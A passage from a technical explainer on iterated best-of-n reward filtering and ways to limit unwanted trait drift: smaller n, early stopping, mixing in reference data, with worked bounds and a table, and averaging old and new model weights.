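A developer can limit shifts in traits that nobody has identified by using a smaller *n* or stopping after fewer rounds. Reducing *n* from 16 to 4 lowers the worst-case shift in any yes-or-no trait from 78 to 47 percentage points, but the kept answers gain 42 per cent less reward.

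If a trait rises linearly with reward, lowering *n* does not reduce how much the trait grows per point of reward. Length, for example, would grow by 42 per cent less, as reward would, but would catch up if the developer later ran more rounds to recover the lost reward. Lowering *n* helps more with rare behaviours that always win the ranking, because their share of the kept answers grows almost in proportion to *n*, much faster than reward does.

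Stopping early may also cost no quality at all, because the measured reward can keep rising after true quality has peaked.

### Mixing in reference data

Another restraint is to include reference data, which is human-written or base-model text, in every round's training set. Ferbach and colleagues proved that this can keep the model close to the reference data however many rounds it goes through. Let *c* be the share of the training set that consists of selected answers, and *K* the number of candidates for each selection. If the model starts out matching the reference data and *c* is below 1/*K*, its KL divergence from that data never exceeds log *M*, where

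*M* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *cK*)

The reason is that selection can make an answer at most *K* times as common in one round:

1. Suppose no answer is currently more than *M* times as common as in the reference data.
2. After selection, it is at most *KM* times as common among the selected answers.
3. In the mixed training set, it is at most (1 − *c*) + *cKM* times as common.
4. If *cK* is below 1, this limit stops growing when *M* = (1 − *cK*)⁻¹(1 − *c*), which is the formula above.

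The same steps apply to best-of-*n*, with *n* in place of *K*. The limit covers any trait, including one nobody has thought of. With *n* = 4 and 80 per cent reference data, *M* is 4, so if the model copies its training set exactly, a behaviour found in 1 per cent of the reference data can never appear in more than 4 per cent of the model's answers.

The table shows the downside of this under best-of-4 with exact copying. The base model's rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rare behaviour starts in 1 per cent of responses, and a response that shows it always ranks above those that don't.

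| Reference data | Mean reward after three rounds | Rare behaviour after three rounds | Rare behaviour in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34 | 47% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 10% | 46% |
| 80% | 0.27 | 2.4% | 3.3% |

In this example, filtering less limits the rare behaviour better than adding reference data does. One round of best-of-4 without reference data reaches a reward of 1.03 and raises the behaviour to only 4 per cent. One round of best-of-2 reaches 0.56 and raises it to 2 per cent, a higher reward and a lower rate than three rounds with 80 per cent reference data produce.

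Reference data is more useful for preventing losses. Suppose 10 per cent of the base model's answers have a trait, such as a plain style, that always makes them rank last. Under best-of-4, such an answer is kept only if all four candidates have the trait, so the share of such answers falls to 0.01 per cent in one round. With 50 per cent reference data, the share can never fall below 5 per cent. Meta's developers probably relied on a similar effect when they reused samples from earlier versions of Llama 2 after its rhyming declined.

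Ferbach and colleagues also proved that average *e*^*r* stays above its starting value, though the guaranteed gain can be small. In the earlier example with four candidates, using 50 per cent reference data lowers the guaranteed gain in the first round from 0.25 to 0.03.

The condition on *c* may be stricter than practice requires. In the CIFAR-10 run where real images kept the class proportions roughly even, Ferbach and colleagues used two-thirds real images and one-third selected ones, and the reward still rose before levelling off. They kept one generated image in 20. If each was chosen from a separate set of 20, the proof would have required a mix with less than 5 per cent selected images.

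### Later results on reference data

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended the theory to people with different tastes and inconsistent choices. They proved that if reference data makes up more than 1 − 1/*K* of the training set, where *K* is the number of candidates, the loop settles on a single outcome, and a small change in the rewards changes that outcome only slightly. With four candidates, the reference data must exceed 75 per cent. Ferbach and colleagues' proof has the same threshold.

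Without reference data, a tiny change in reward can completely alter the final outcome. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt, each with probability one half and the same reward. If ties are broken at random, the shares stay equal on average. If one answer earned an extra 0.01 points, it would eventually replace the other. This would take hundreds of rounds under the soft selection that Zhao and colleagues study. But best-of-*n* selects by rank, so at *n* = 4 the favoured answer's share rises from 50 to 94 per cent in one round. With 80 per cent reference data, the share would settle at about 59 per cent.

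People's preferences may also change as they get used to a model's style. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. Without reference data, an output with a large enough early advantage can take over completely, and users come to prefer it. Adding enough reference data makes the model and its users settle on the same outcome wherever they start.

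This could matter to a developer who keeps collecting new human comparisons to retrain the reward model. But guaranteeing a single outcome may take an impractical amount of reference data. The proof includes a bound on how much a difference between two models can grow in a round of selection. With moderately decisive users (*τ* = 1), the bound is about 139, which alone guarantees a single outcome only if selected answers make up less than 1 per cent of the training set. Wei and colleagues also propose a method for choosing the reference data and its share together, to preserve a chosen level of diversity at the lowest cost.

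All these proofs assume that the reference data represents everything the developer wants to preserve, which is hard to achieve for a language model. Lin and colleagues trained on up to four times as much pre-training text as alignment data, but this was still only about 0.01 per cent of the original pre-training text. On two of three benchmarks, averaging the old and new models preserved abilities better than this method did, relative to the reward given up.

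### Averaging the old and new models

Model averaging requires no reference data. The developer takes each weight in the model before filtering, *θ*₀, and the corresponding weight afterwards, *θ*, and combines them:

*θ*(average) = (1 − *α*)*θ*₀ + *αθ*

The averaged model is the old model at *α* = 0 and the new one at *α* = 1. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, LoRA, and training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. All of these methods reduced the loss of abilities such as translation and reading comprehension, but they also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly every alternative across the settings they tried.

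Averaging also takes little compute to tune, because the developer can test many values of *α* without retraining. If every trait changed in proportion to *α*, the gain in reward would shrink along with the side effects, and averaging would have no advantage. Lin and colleagues suggest that averaging does better than this because the old and new models can rely on different features that are useful for both kinds of task, and the averaged model keeps some features from each.

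Lin and colleagues' experiments support this for the model's lower layers, which process the text first and probably represent features that many tasks share. Averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the scores on other tasks. They therefore developed a version that chooses a separate *α* for each part of the model, which improved the trade-off further.
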